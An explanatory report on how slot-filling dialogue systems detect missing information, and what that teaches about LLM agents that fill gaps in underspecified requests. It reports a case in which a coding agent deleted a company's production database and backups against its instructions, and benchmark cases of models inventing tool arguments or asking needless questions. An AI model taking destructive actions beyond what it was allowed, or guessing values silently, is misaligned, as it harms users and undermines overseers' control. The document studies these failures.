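# What slot-filling dialogue systems teach about knowing when a task is underspecified

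## Frames, slots and requests that leave something out

A slot-filling dialogue system carries out one kind of task, such as booking a flight or looking up a train, by collecting a fixed list of details from the user in conversation. A developer writes the list in advance, so the system can always check which details are missing and ask for them. Agents built on large language models (LLMs, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) take free-form requests that no developer foresaw, so most of those requests have no such list. When a detail is missing, the agent often fills it in itself and carries on. This is harmless if the detail is the name of a new file, but may do great harm if it is the name of a database to delete.

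### Frames and slots

The pattern for slot-filling systems comes from GUS (Genial Understander System), a program that Bobrow, Kaplan and colleagues built at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and described in *GUS, A Frame-Driven Dialog System* (1977). GUS played a travel agent, but it could arrange only a simple return trip to a single city in California, and it relied on the client to cooperate. Its designers deliberately kept the domain small so that the program could hold a fairly realistic conversation without covering all of English or all of human knowledge. The client also came with a specific purpose, which limited what the client was likely to want.

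*Dialog system design* (Maas, 2022), a set of Stanford lecture slides, reproduces one of GUS's conversations. The client opens by asking to go to San Diego on May 28, which gives both the destination and the date. GUS asks what time the client wants to leave. The client instead says they must be in San Diego before 10 am, and GUS proposes a flight that lands at 9.15. It then asks for a name, confirms the outward flight and moves on to the return date.

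A slot-filling system represents each kind of task with a *frame*, a data structure made up of *slots* for the pieces of information the system needs to carry out the task. Each slot has a type that limits what can go into it, so a city slot accepts "Hong Kong" but not "tomorrow". A type can itself be a frame, as the date type was in GUS, with slots for a month name, a day between 1 and 31, a year, and a weekday.

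The table below shows a simple flight frame. The slots and questions come from Maas's slides, and the last column is based on *Promoting Portability in Dialogue Management*, in which Polifroni and Chung described the requirements of a flight system at MIT in 2002.

| Slot | Type | Question to the user | Required or optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | city | What city are you leaving from? | required |
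| Destination | city | Where are you going? | required |
| Departure date | date | What day would you like to leave? | required |
| Departure time | time | What time would you like to leave? | optional |
| Airline | airline | What is your preferred airline? | optional |

A *slot schema* lists every slot for a task, with its type, its allowed values and whether it is required. The *dialogue state* is the system's current record of which slots have values and what those values are. The simplest systems ask the user the question beside each empty slot until every slot is filled. The last column of the table records a developer's advance judgment that a traveler who mentions no airline will probably accept any airline, but one who mentions no date will not accept just any date.

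A system has to extract three things from ordinary language to fill a frame. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate them in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook, with the sentence "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday." Domain classification assigns the sentence to air travel rather than alarm clocks or calendars. Intent determination identifies the task as showing flights. The domain and intent together determine which frame to fill. Slot filling then takes Boston as the origin, San Francisco as the destination, Tuesday as the date and morning as the time.

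The earliest systems did this with handwritten rules. Later ones train a model to label every word. Each slot has one tag for the word that begins its value and another for words that continue it, and a catch-all tag covers words that belong to no slot. For *n* slots that makes 2*n* + 1 tags, or eleven for the frame above. "San" gets the tag that begins a destination, "Francisco" the tag that continues one, and "flights" the catch-all. A dictionary can then turn "San Francisco" or "SF" into the airport code SFO. The optional airline slot in the example is empty, but every required slot has a value, so the system can search.

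According to Jurafsky and Martin, frames of this kind were the dominant industrial design for more than 30 years. Around 2010 they reached the general public through phone assistants such as Apple's Siri. Their narrowness was always a limitation. Maas recounts that between 2013 and 2017, startups such as GoButler and Magic offered text-message assistants that would do anything a customer asked. Human operators could do the work while the companies gathered data to automate it. But the data did not cover all the tasks people might want, and acting on a request often still took a person. The experiment mostly produced more assistants limited to narrow tasks.

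### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

An *LLM agent* is a large language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model itself only produces text. A *tool call* is a piece of that text in an agreed format, which names a function and gives values for its parameters. For the Boston request it might look like this:

`search_flights(origin="BOS", destination="SFO", date="2026-12-08")`

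Each function has a *tool schema*, which lists its parameters, their types and which are required. This is very close to a slot schema, and *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) is about the resemblance. In schema-guided dialogue, a descendant of GUS, each service has a machine-readable description with a name, a plain-language explanation, a list of required slots, and optional slots that often have default values. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, plays a similar role for agents.

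A separate program, called the *harness*, runs the call and returns the result to the model. It also supplies the model's context and may give the model a way to ask the user questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for agents that write code and run commands. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a request to another program, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the turn ends. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* adds that the people who build a harness also decide when the agent should stop and how it handles errors. Many harnesses let the user choose how much to supervise, from approving every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to no approval at all.

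Whether an agent asks the user a question before doing something irreversible depends on both the model and the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar point about testing, that any score for "an agent" is a score for the model and harness together. It also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. An agent can say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

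### What a request can leave open

A task is *underspecified* when the request and the available context do not settle which action the user wants. For example, "Book my usual flight" is underspecified unless the agent can read the user's past bookings. In operations work on live computer systems, Ji and colleagues say that a request may leave out the operation to perform, the object to perform it on, or how far the operation may reach.

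Researchers define "underspecified" differently. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a set of test tasks for agents, call a task underspecified if its goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses the term only for missing information and treats ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which problem the user means to pose, as a separate problem. The broader definition seems better suited to agents, since missing information and ambiguity both leave the right action unsettled when the agent acts. The two still need different fixes, and both are easy to confuse with three other situations.

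Information is *missing* when the user never gave it. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. One model picked Apple on its own, looked up its symbol and added it. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added that too and left Apple on the list. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* argues that such gaps are hard to detect because they leave no trace in the request and because users can rarely know what the model lacks. That is probably right in general, but it cannot be the whole explanation. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether agents hold back when they should, includes an instruction whose broken grammar is a sign that something is missing, and the model still went ahead.

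Information is *ambiguous* when the user gave it but it fits more than one reading. Ji and colleagues use references such as "the old one" where several objects match. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, ambiguity is the easier problem to notice, since the competing readings are there in the request. That is true of some verbs, but "the old one" looks clear until someone lists the directory and finds four candidates. Even when an ambiguity is visible in the request, models don't always ask about it. *AgentAbstain* discusses five cases built on verbs with more than one practical meaning, such as "finalize", and no model raised the ambiguity with the user in any of them. These cases were selected, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

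A system can also fill a slot with a *misheard or misread value*. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a request for an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104, from which a system extracts the right person and room but records the time as 11:30. All three slots are full, so a check for empty slots doesn't catch the error. Speech systems made such errors constantly, and their designers developed ways to confirm values.

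Other requests are complete but impossible, so asking for more details doesn't help. GUS could not have arranged a return trip to Boston even if the client had supplied every date and time, because it only handled cities in California. *AWARE-US* (2026) addresses such requests, where the agent has to work out which of the user's conditions to relax, and notes that researchers have given them less attention than unclear ones. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, places judging whether a task is feasible on a lower tier than detecting that an instruction lacks required information.

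Finally, the user may be *happy to leave a detail open*. A traveler who names no airline may not care which one they fly. In the dialogue state, this looks the same as missing information, and the system can go ahead only because the schema marks the slot as optional. An agent with an open-ended request has no such mark and must judge for itself what the user cares about. It can also ask too much. *AgentAbstain* also records a case in which an unnecessary request for clarification blocked a harmless action.

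### Filling the gap

*Gap-filling* means supplying a value or constraint that the user did not give, whether by default, inference or guess. Frames have involved gap-filling from the start. Marvin Minsky's 1974 paper *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* set out frames as a general theory of knowledge, in which a frame's slots normally come filled with default values, including many details that nothing in the situation supports. For example, someone who hears about a kitchen assumes it has a sink. The default values in a slot schema also fill gaps, but a developer chose them and anyone can look them up.

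An agent's guesses may be much harder to see, because an agent can fill a gap without saying so. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, sorts their reactions to an underspecified query into three kinds: asking the user, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed. Stating the assumption is very useful in a written answer, because a reader who disagrees with it can ask for another draft, but much less useful when the agent's next step is to delete something.

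*Unsafe gap-filling* is gap-filling followed by an action that does harm, or is hard to undo, if the supplied value is wrong. An agent that has to save a summary and picks the name `summary.txt` has filled a gap harmlessly, provided it does not overwrite an existing file, since the user can easily rename it. Picking which backups to delete is unsafe because a wrong choice may be impossible to reverse. The same guess can be safe or unsafe depending on the action that follows. If an agent guesses wrong about which folder the user meant, listing the contents does no harm, but emptying the folder may destroy files the user needs.

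A real case occurred in spring 2026 at PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses depend on. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports the chief executive's account. A coding agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine job in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the company's production database and its backups. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and quotes the agent's reply when the chief executive asked why: "I guessed instead of verifying."

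The model wrote that reply after the deletion, so the reply is weak evidence of what led to it. An underspecified request also doesn't fully explain the case. Ji and colleagues trace the accident to an instruction that did not enforce its intended scope, which was staging only, whereas Chandler reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. On either account, nobody had asked the agent to delete that volume.

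### Two requests

Suppose a user types "Book me a flight to San Francisco on Tuesday." The origin slot in the frame above is required but still empty, so the system asks the question prepared for it. The airline slot is also empty, but the system can leave it empty.

Suppose the user types "Clean up the old backups." "Clean up" might mean delete, compress or move to cheaper storage. "Old" might mean older than a month, or everything except the latest copy. The user has not said which machine, or whether the company must keep some copies for legal reasons, which in Huang and colleagues' terms is a missing constraint. The tool schema is almost no help here. A tool that runs commands on a computer may have only one required parameter, the command itself, and the model can always fill it in without resolving any of these questions.

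The contrast between these two requests raises three questions. Which of the mechanisms that slot-filling systems use to detect and close gaps carry over to LLM agents? Where do they fail when nobody can list the slots in advance? And do *hybrid designs* reduce unsafe gap-filling in practice? In these designs, a language model interprets the request, and an explicit schema or rule determines whether the system has enough information to act.

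## How a system finds an empty required slot

Given the request "Book me a flight to San Francisco on Tuesday", a slot-filling system finds the empty origin slot with a short loop. It picks a frame, extracts the values the user has given, checks the required slots and asks for the first empty one. It repeats this until every required slot is filled, then acts. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the early commercial systems had no other strategy.

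### The loop in VoiceXML

*Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for automated telephone services, defines an exact version of the loop. A developer writes a *form*, which serves as the frame, and a program called an interpreter runs it over the phone, following rules called the Form Interpretation Algorithm.

A form is an ordered list of items. Most of them are fields, which correspond to slots. Each field has a spoken prompt, a grammar that defines which answers the system can recognize, and a variable that normally starts as `undefined`. Other items include an opening item, which asks a general question at the start of the call, and blocks, which run code, for example to send the finished request to a server.

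Every item also has a *guard condition*, which determines whether the loop can visit it. By default, this only tests whether the item's variable has a value. A developer can add a further condition, for example that a field comes into play only once two other fields have values. If *v*ᵢ is the variable of the *i*-th item and *c*ᵢ is its extra condition (true unless the developer writes one), the item the loop visits next is

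next = min { *i* : *v*ᵢ = undefined and *c*ᵢ = true }

Each pass through the loop has three phases. In the select phase, the interpreter uses this formula to choose an item. In the collect phase, it plays the prompt and waits for the caller to speak or press keys. In the process phase, it copies what it recognized into the variables and runs any code the developer attached to them. Then it starts again from the top of the form.

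A failed answer needs very little special treatment. In one of W3C's examples, a service offers coffee, tea, milk or nothing. If a caller asks for orange juice, which is outside the grammar, the variable stays undefined and the next pass selects the same field. Developers can also empty a field on purpose. In a form that takes card payments, code clears the card number if the caller has chosen American Express and the number doesn't have 15 digits, so the loop goes back to that field.

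To let one utterance fill several fields, the developer adds a grammar that covers the whole form. The interpreter then copies each recognized value into the field with the matching name, even if the system had just asked about a different field. An example weather service in the standard opens by asking for a city and state together. If the caller says only "California", the service asks which city. If the caller stays silent twice, it asks for the state and the city separately.

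### A flight booking, pass by pass

Suppose a developer turns the flight frame into a VoiceXML form. Its items are, in order, an opening question, the origin, the destination, the departure date, the trip type (one way or return), the return date, the departure time, the airline, and a block that runs the search. The return date has the extra condition that the trip type is "return".

VoiceXML has no way to mark a slot as optional, but a developer can get the same effect by giving the departure time and the airline a condition that is always false. The system then never asks about them. A caller who mentions an airline still fills that field, because the condition only controls which fields the loop can ask about.

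The caller begins with "Book me a flight to San Francisco on Tuesday."

| Pass | Item selected | Why the loop selects it | Values recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening question | No item has a value yet | destination = San Francisco; departure date = Tuesday |
| 2 | Origin | It is the first empty field | origin = Boston |
| 3 | Trip type | The destination and departure date already have values | trip type = return |
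| 4 | Return date | It is empty and its condition has become true | return date = Friday |
| 5 | Search block | The only empty fields left are optional | none; the system runs the search |

If the caller had wanted a one-way ticket, the condition on the return date would have stayed false, and the loop would have gone straight from the trip type to the search.

The loop also does not infer one slot's value from another on its own. Suppose that in the second pass the caller answers "Boston, and I'm coming back on Friday." The interpreter records the origin and the return date, then asks whether the trip is one way or return, because the trip type is still undefined. A human agent would not ask that. The developer can prevent the question only by writing a rule that sets the trip type whenever the caller gives a return date.

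### Why the check is reliable, and what it takes for granted

The check for an empty slot works well because a variable either holds a value or is undefined. The program can test this directly, without estimating what the user meant or its own confidence. The same dialogue state always leads to the same next question, and a developer can read the form in advance and list every question the system could ask.

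Speech systems also score confidence, but the check for empty fields doesn't use the score. In VoiceXML, each recognized answer gets a confidence score that helps the system judge whether it heard the caller correctly. In one W3C example, the form rejects the name of a state if the score is below 0.4.

The check depends on three things it can't verify. One is that the system has picked the right frame. VoiceXML lets a caller change frames mid-conversation. If a caller who is asked about a hotel starts talking about a rental car, the interpreter can switch to the rental form and pass the utterance to it. But if a caller wants to move an existing flight to Tuesday and the system opens the booking form, it will fill every slot correctly and book a second flight.

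The check also depends on the developer having listed every slot that matters, because it cannot detect a slot that is missing from the form. The flight form above has no slot for the number of passengers. If a caller were traveling with a child, the system would fill every required slot and then search for one seat.

Lastly, extraction must leave a slot empty when the user said nothing about it. The older methods mostly guarantee this. A VoiceXML grammar returns only values that match something the caller said or keyed in. The word-labeling models that Jurafsky and Martin describe attach slot names to words in the sentence, so they have nothing to put in a city slot when the sentence doesn't mention a city. Either method can misrecognize a city or put it in the wrong slot, but neither adds a city that has no basis in the user's input.

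Developers can make exceptions. If a caller to the weather service says only "Los Angeles", the service doesn't ask for the state, because a rule fills in California. This gap-filling is fairly harmless because a comment beside the rule explains it ("Most of our customers are in LA"), the rule applies to only one city, and the service reads the city and state back before giving the forecast.

### Tool schemas as slot schemas

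An LLM agent that can search for flights has a tool schema something like this:

```
{
  "name": "search_flights",
  "description": "Find flights between two cities on a given date",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin":      {"type": "string", "description": "Airport code"},
      "destination": {"type": "string", "description": "Airport code"},
      "date":        {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"},
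      "airline":     {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "date"]
  }
}
```

This is a slot schema in a different notation, with the function as the frame and its parameters as the slots. It lacks only a prepared question for each slot, which a language model can easily write. A program with a record of what the user has said could run the VoiceXML loop almost unchanged on this schema.

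Most agents have no such record. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) contrasts them with earlier dialogue systems, in which a model had to write out the dialogue state and the system derived the tool call from it. A tool-calling model writes the call directly and tracks the state only implicitly, so a program has no explicit origin slot to check for a missing value. The model reads the request, determines whether it has enough information and writes the arguments in one stretch of text.

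The harness can still validate the call before running it, but by then the gap may have gone. For the request above, a model might write:

`search_flights(origin="JFK", destination="SFO", date="2026-12-08")`

A call with JFK as the origin passes validation if every required parameter is present and has the right type. Validation would catch a missing origin or a number in place of the airport code, but it can't detect that the user's request didn't mention New York. JFK might still be right if the model took it from the user's profile or an earlier message, so a system has to track where each value came from to distinguish these cases from a guess.

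Marking a value as required therefore makes a slot-filling system ask the user for it, whereas in a tool schema the mark means that a call without the value will fail. The model can avoid that failure by asking the user or by making up a value, and either value would satisfy the schema.

### How often models call the tool anyway

The cleanest measurement comes from Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), whose benchmark *When2Call* has 3,652 questions that need a tool to answer. They started with human-written questions from an older tool-calling test, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. For 1,062 of them, they picked one required parameter and had a language model rewrite the question to remove that parameter's value. They used only tools with at least two required parameters, so that part of the question would remain.

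The model under test chooses among four responses: answer directly, call the tool, ask for the missing information, or say that it can't help. For open models, Ross and colleagues took the response with the highest probability as the model's choice. Asking is always the right choice when a parameter is missing, so a slot-filling system with accurate extraction would ask on all 1,062 questions that lack one and on none of the 1,295 that include everything the tool needs. The table gives the results for four models, where 70B means 70 billion weights.

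| Model (tested by April 2025) | Value missing: asked for it | Value missing: called the tool | Nothing missing: asked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 95% | under 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 34% | 13% |
| xLAM 7B | 60% | 31% | 30% |

Newer models have superseded all four, but the last column still matters as much as the first. xLAM 7B asked about as often as the Qwen models when a value was missing, but it also asked in almost a third of the cases where nothing was missing, so many of its questions reflect a general tendency to ask. The larger Qwen model has ten times as many weights as the smaller one but asked only slightly more often.

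Ross and colleagues also tested three GPT-4 models on a smaller set of 300 questions, using a language model as judge. GPT-4 Turbo chose the right kind of response 64% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. These scores combine all the kinds of question, so they don't show how often either model made up a missing value. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

Researchers disagree about why models fill in a missing argument instead of asking for it. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain that models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so a model writing a call tends to put something plausible where an argument belongs. Ross and colleagues attribute the behavior to training data, since public datasets for tool calling contain many examples of calls and few of questions.

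The second explanation fits the numbers better. All these models learned by predicting text, yet one called the tool in 95% of the cases with a missing value and another in 31%. Training examples also change the behavior. When Ross and colleagues added questions like those in their benchmark to the training data of an 8B model, it asked for the missing value 71% of the time, up from 27%. But it also asked needlessly in 10% of the complete cases, up from under 2%. The training questions came from the same procedure as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on requests that real users write.

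### Telling the model to check first

Wang and colleagues tried to restore the missing step with an instruction. To collect faulty requests, they had ten volunteers each write one request for each of 100 real web tools, 1,000 in all. Of the faulty requests, 56% lacked key information, such as the time for an alarm. Another 11% contained an ambiguous value, such as the title of a film that exists in several versions. A further 17% contained wrong values, and 15% asked for something the tools could not do.

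A check for empty slots can catch only requests that lack information. It misses a wrong password or an ambiguous film title because the slot is filled. The volunteers could also see the tools' descriptions as they wrote. People who have never seen a tool's list of parameters probably leave out more.

To build their NoisyToolBench benchmark, Wang and colleagues edited 200 clear requests by hand so that each had one of these faults. They also wrote the question a good agent should ask and the answer to it. A program simulates the user. It gives the prepared answer if the agent's question is close enough to the expected one, and otherwise replies that it can't provide more information.

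Each model ran first with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and then with an added instruction to compare the request with the tool's documentation before every call and ask the user for any missing argument. This is the required-slot check, carried out by the model instead of a program. The table shows results for requests that lacked key information.

| Model | Asked the right question | With the instruction | Made the right calls | With the instruction |
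|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024 version) | 24% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025) | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |
| o3-mini (early 2025) | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |

Newer models have superseded all of these too. Most strikingly, without the instruction, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, almost never asked. They sometimes worked out or guessed the right value, and o3-mini made the right calls in 16% of cases without asking any suitable questions. With the instruction, o3-mini asked the right question 78% of the time, so it could find most of the gaps. By default, it either didn't look for them or found them and went ahead anyway.

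The instruction did little harm. GPT-4o asked an average of 0.62 irrelevant or repeated questions per task, and Wang and colleagues report that performance on 200 clear requests did not drop. But the instruction did not make the check reliable. Even GPT-4o missed one gap in ten, whereas a program that compared a record of the user's values with the required list would miss none. GPT-4o also made the right calls in only 58% of cases, so it often asked the right question and then failed at a later step. These figures are somewhat rough because, judging by the scores, there were about 50 requests for each kind of fault, and the automatic grading agreed with human graders 90% of the time.

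### Missing values in longer conversations

In practice, a value may be missing in the middle of a long task, after several successful calls. The Berkeley leaderboard, which Patil, Mao and colleagues describe as the standard test of tool calling in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025), now covers this case. Its four categories of multi-turn conversations include a basic set and a set in which the user leaves out a parameter. Each category has 200 conversations, according to *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which reruns these tests. Patil, Mao and colleagues found that the best models did very well on single calls but still had trouble with memory and with decisions over many steps.

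The newest missing-parameter scores in this report come from *Synthesize and Reward* (June 2026), a study of training methods that includes scores for four small open models before any extra training. The best, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, scored 44.5% on the basic conversations and 26.0% on those with a missing parameter. The weakest, the older Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 17.0% and 10.0%. Qwen3 4B fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, and Qwen3 8B from 30.5% to 19.5%. Each category had 200 conversations, so chance could account for part of the drop in any one model, but all four lost between 36% and 42% of their basic score.

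These scores don't measure how often models ask for missing information. Ross and colleagues point out that the leaderboard records whether the model made a tool call when it shouldn't have, and ignores what it did instead. A model can also notice the gap, ask a good question and then fail the conversation through an unrelated mistake, which is likely for models that fail most of the basic conversations. The four models have between 4 and 8 billion weights, so their results are weak evidence about the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

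Results can also differ between runs of the same test. *CAREFUL-Bench* notes that open models don't always give the same output twice, even at a setting that should remove nearly all the randomness, and that long chains of reasoning make the differences bigger. A model may therefore ask for a missing origin in one run but not in another, whereas the VoiceXML loop asks every time.

Lu and colleagues at Apple built a more interactive test in August 2024. It has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools for tasks such as sending messages, setting reminders and changing phone settings, and a language model plays the user. The first message contains everything the agent needs in some scenarios, but in others it is ambiguous or incomplete, so the agent has to ask for details. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the agent's behavior matches a set of required steps. GPT-4o scored 84.2 when the first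 message was complete and 74.7 when it wasn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 63.1 to 37.3, while Claude 3 Sonnet hardly changed, scoring 69.1 and 69.7. All three models are now obsolete. The incomplete scenarios also take more turns, so failing to notice gaps doesn't explain the whole drop.

Another set of scenarios removes a tool that the agent needs. In one, the agent has to work out the time between two dates but cannot look up the current time. GPT-4 made up a timestamp and passed it to the tool that calculates the difference. It only needed to recognize that a required value was unavailable, without asking the user anything. Lu and colleagues gave runs like this a score of zero, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0 across these scenarios. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, scored 76.8, mainly because it often failed to call any tool.

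## Separating what the user said from what the system assumed

Checking for empty slots is only as reliable as the system's record of what the user said. Once a system has written JFK into the origin slot, it has no reason to ask about the origin, even if the user never mentioned New York. Slot-filling systems maintain this record through *dialogue state tracking*, and researchers have measured in some detail where it fails.

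### The record after each turn

A tracker takes the conversation so far as its input. After each user turn it outputs the whole frame, with a value or a special marker in every slot. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the output sums up everything the user has asked for since the start, not just the latest sentence. For a flight booking, the record might develop like this:

| The user's turn | Origin | Destination | Departure date | Airline |
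|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book me a flight to San Francisco on Tuesday." | none | San Francisco | Tuesday | none |
| "From Boston. I don't mind which airline." | Boston | San Francisco | Tuesday | don't care |
| "Sorry, I meant Wednesday." | Boston | San Francisco | Wednesday | don't care |

In the last turn, the tracker overwrites Tuesday. The program that runs the search reads only the record, so the old date can't affect the results. But the tracker first has to recognize the sentence as a correction, since a traveler who mentions a second day may be giving a return date. This is harder in speech because frustrated callers talk louder and exaggerate their syllables, and according to Jurafsky and Martin, speech recognizers make more errors on corrections than on normal sentences.

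### Wrong values and missing values

The *slot error rate* compares the slots a system has filled with the correct ones, known as reference slots:

slot error rate = (inserted + deleted + substituted slots) / reference slots

Suppose a user asks for a flight from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday morning, a request with four reference slots. The system gets both cities right, records Thursday instead of Tuesday, misses "morning" and adds United as the airline. That makes one substitution, one deletion and one insertion, so the slot error rate is 3/4, or 75%.

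These errors count equally in the formula, but some do more harm than others. If the system misses a required value, it asks for it, so the user only has to repeat something. But if it records the wrong date, the slot is full and it goes ahead without asking. It also goes ahead when it misses an optional value such as "morning", and searches the whole day as if the slot were filled with "any time". In both cases, the system doesn't ask because it treats the slot as settled.

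Language models make both kinds of error, and the mix depends on how they are queried. *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking* (Hegde, Kesiraju and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model, OLMo 7B. When given each slot's name and asked only for the value, the model recovered 78% of the correct slots. When it also had to produce the slot names, it recovered 53%. Supplying the names therefore helped it recover more of what the user had said, but did little to prevent wrong values, since 68% of its answers were correct with the names and 69% without them.

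### "None" and "don't care"

The markers "none" and "don't care" both mean that a slot has no particular value, but the system should respond to them in opposite ways. "None" means the user hasn't mentioned the slot, so the system should ask about it if it is required. "Don't care" means the user has said that any value will do, so the system can go ahead. If the tracker records "don't care" as "none", the system asks a needless question, and if it records "none" as "don't care", the system skips a question it needed to ask.

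Some trackers make this decision explicitly. Google Research's baseline tracker first gives every slot one of three statuses, according to a copy of its documentation on GitVerse. NONE leaves the slot unchanged, DONTCARE records that the user is indifferent, and ACTIVE sends the slot to a second step that predicts a value.

Trackers still often confuse "don't care" with "not mentioned". Much of the evidence comes from MultiWOZ, which contains more than 8,000 conversations between people about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. *Towards LLM-driven Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) examined 2,835 wrong predictions by a model trained on this data, and 46% of them involved "don't care" or "not mentioned". *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) looked at slots that ChatGPT filled when it should have left them at "none". In about 35% of these errors, it filled the slot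 with "don't care", compared with 5% for a tracker trained on the task. Both models are now obsolete, but the causes of the confusion remain.

One reason is that ordinary language is ambiguous. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (2021), a corrected release of the data, gives the example of a user who says the hotel "does not need to have internet though". The user may want a hotel without internet, or may not care either way. The word "hotel" is also ambiguous, because one slot records whether the user wants a hotel or a guesthouse. Someone who asks for "a hotel" may specifically want a hotel rather than a guesthouse, or may just want somewhere to sleep. In the 2023 study, 78% of the errors on that slot were confusions between "hotel" and "not mentioned".

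Another reason is that people labeled the conversations inconsistently. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019) lists "forgotten values" as a common mistake and gives the example of a "don't care" that annotators failed to record. According to *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (2021), the 2.1 release changed the labels of more than 40% of turns. A model can hardly learn a distinction that annotators marked inconsistently, and some of its "errors" are probably errors in the labels.

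An LLM agent needs to make the same distinction but usually has nowhere to store it. Suppose a tool for deleting backups has an optional parameter for the number of copies to keep. A user who types "clean up the old backups" hasn't mentioned the number, while one who adds "keep however many you like" has left it to the agent. If the agent omits the parameter, the tool call looks the same in both cases. A harness could record the distinction separately, much as Hegde and colleagues included "not mentioned" as an explicit value in their prompts.

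### Trackers and unfamiliar schemas

MultiWOZ has one fixed set of slots. A tracker trained on it treats each slot as a label to predict, so a developer who adds a service typically has to collect and label new conversations. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* calls this the "ontology bottleneck".

Google's Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset tests whether a tracker can handle services it wasn't trained on. The tracker receives the schema as part of its input, with a plain-language description of each slot, and matches the user's words to those descriptions. One flight service might have a slot for the number of stops, and another might have a yes-or-no slot for direct flights. A tracker that interprets the descriptions correctly can turn "nonstop" into 0 for the first service and "yes" for the second, even if it was trained on neither.

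*Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking Task at DSTC8* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 25 teams built such trackers. In the test set, 77% of turns involved at least one service absent from the training data. The usual score is *joint goal accuracy*, which *ESAinsTOD* (2026) defines as the share of user turns after which every slot in the record is exactly right. An early mistake therefore counts against every later turn until the tracker corrects it. The winning team scored 92% on familiar services and 85% on unfamiliar ones. Another team did just as well on familiar services but scored only 62% on unfamiliar ones.

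These scores are now out of date, but the experiment resembles what happens when an LLM agent is given a new tool. The agent also has to work from names and descriptions, and *SGD-X* (Lee, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark to measure how much trackers depend on their exact wording. If someone has written a schema, the system can read the required slots from it without any learning, and only the extraction of values gets worse on an unfamiliar service.

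### Does a tracked state make a language model reliable?

Recent language models do poorly on MultiWOZ unless they are trained on it. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, measured a joint goal accuracy of 32.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, with instructions alone, and 38.4% when they added examples. Their own tracker, which uses small trained networks to identify the relevant slots and then has Claude fill in the values, scored 65.2%. *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025) found a similar gap in spoken conversations, where trained Gemma models clearly beat a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

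A trained tracker learns to interpret what users say, but it also learns the habits of the people who labeled the data, which a prompted model has to guess. Joint goal accuracy can't separate these two advantages, so it doesn't show that Claude misunderstood users two-thirds of the time. A more useful test is whether an accurate record leads to better actions.

Dokme and Heck (2026) ran this test in *Lost with a Map*, after first looking inside models that have no explicit record. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Just before eight open models wrote a database query, probes could identify fairly well which slots were active. But they recovered a slot's exact value in only 18% to 31% of cases, compared with 96% to 99% at the point in the conversation where the user had stated it. The models seem to retrieve values from the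 conversation when they need them, instead of keeping an updated record.

This makes corrections risky, because the old value remains in the model's input. Dokme and Heck collected cases in which a model had queried the database with a value the user had already replaced. Hiding the original mention of the old value and running the query again fixed 17 of 28 such errors in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Hiding unrelated text fixed only about one in ten. Once the tracker in a slot-filling system overwrites "Tuesday", the word no longer affects the query, but in these models it can still do so several turns later.

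They then compared several ways of forming the query, using five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and 1,000 simulated user goals for each. The last column shows how often a method kept the query correct when the model's draft was already correct.

| How the system formed the query | Query exactly right | Task succeeded | Correct drafts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
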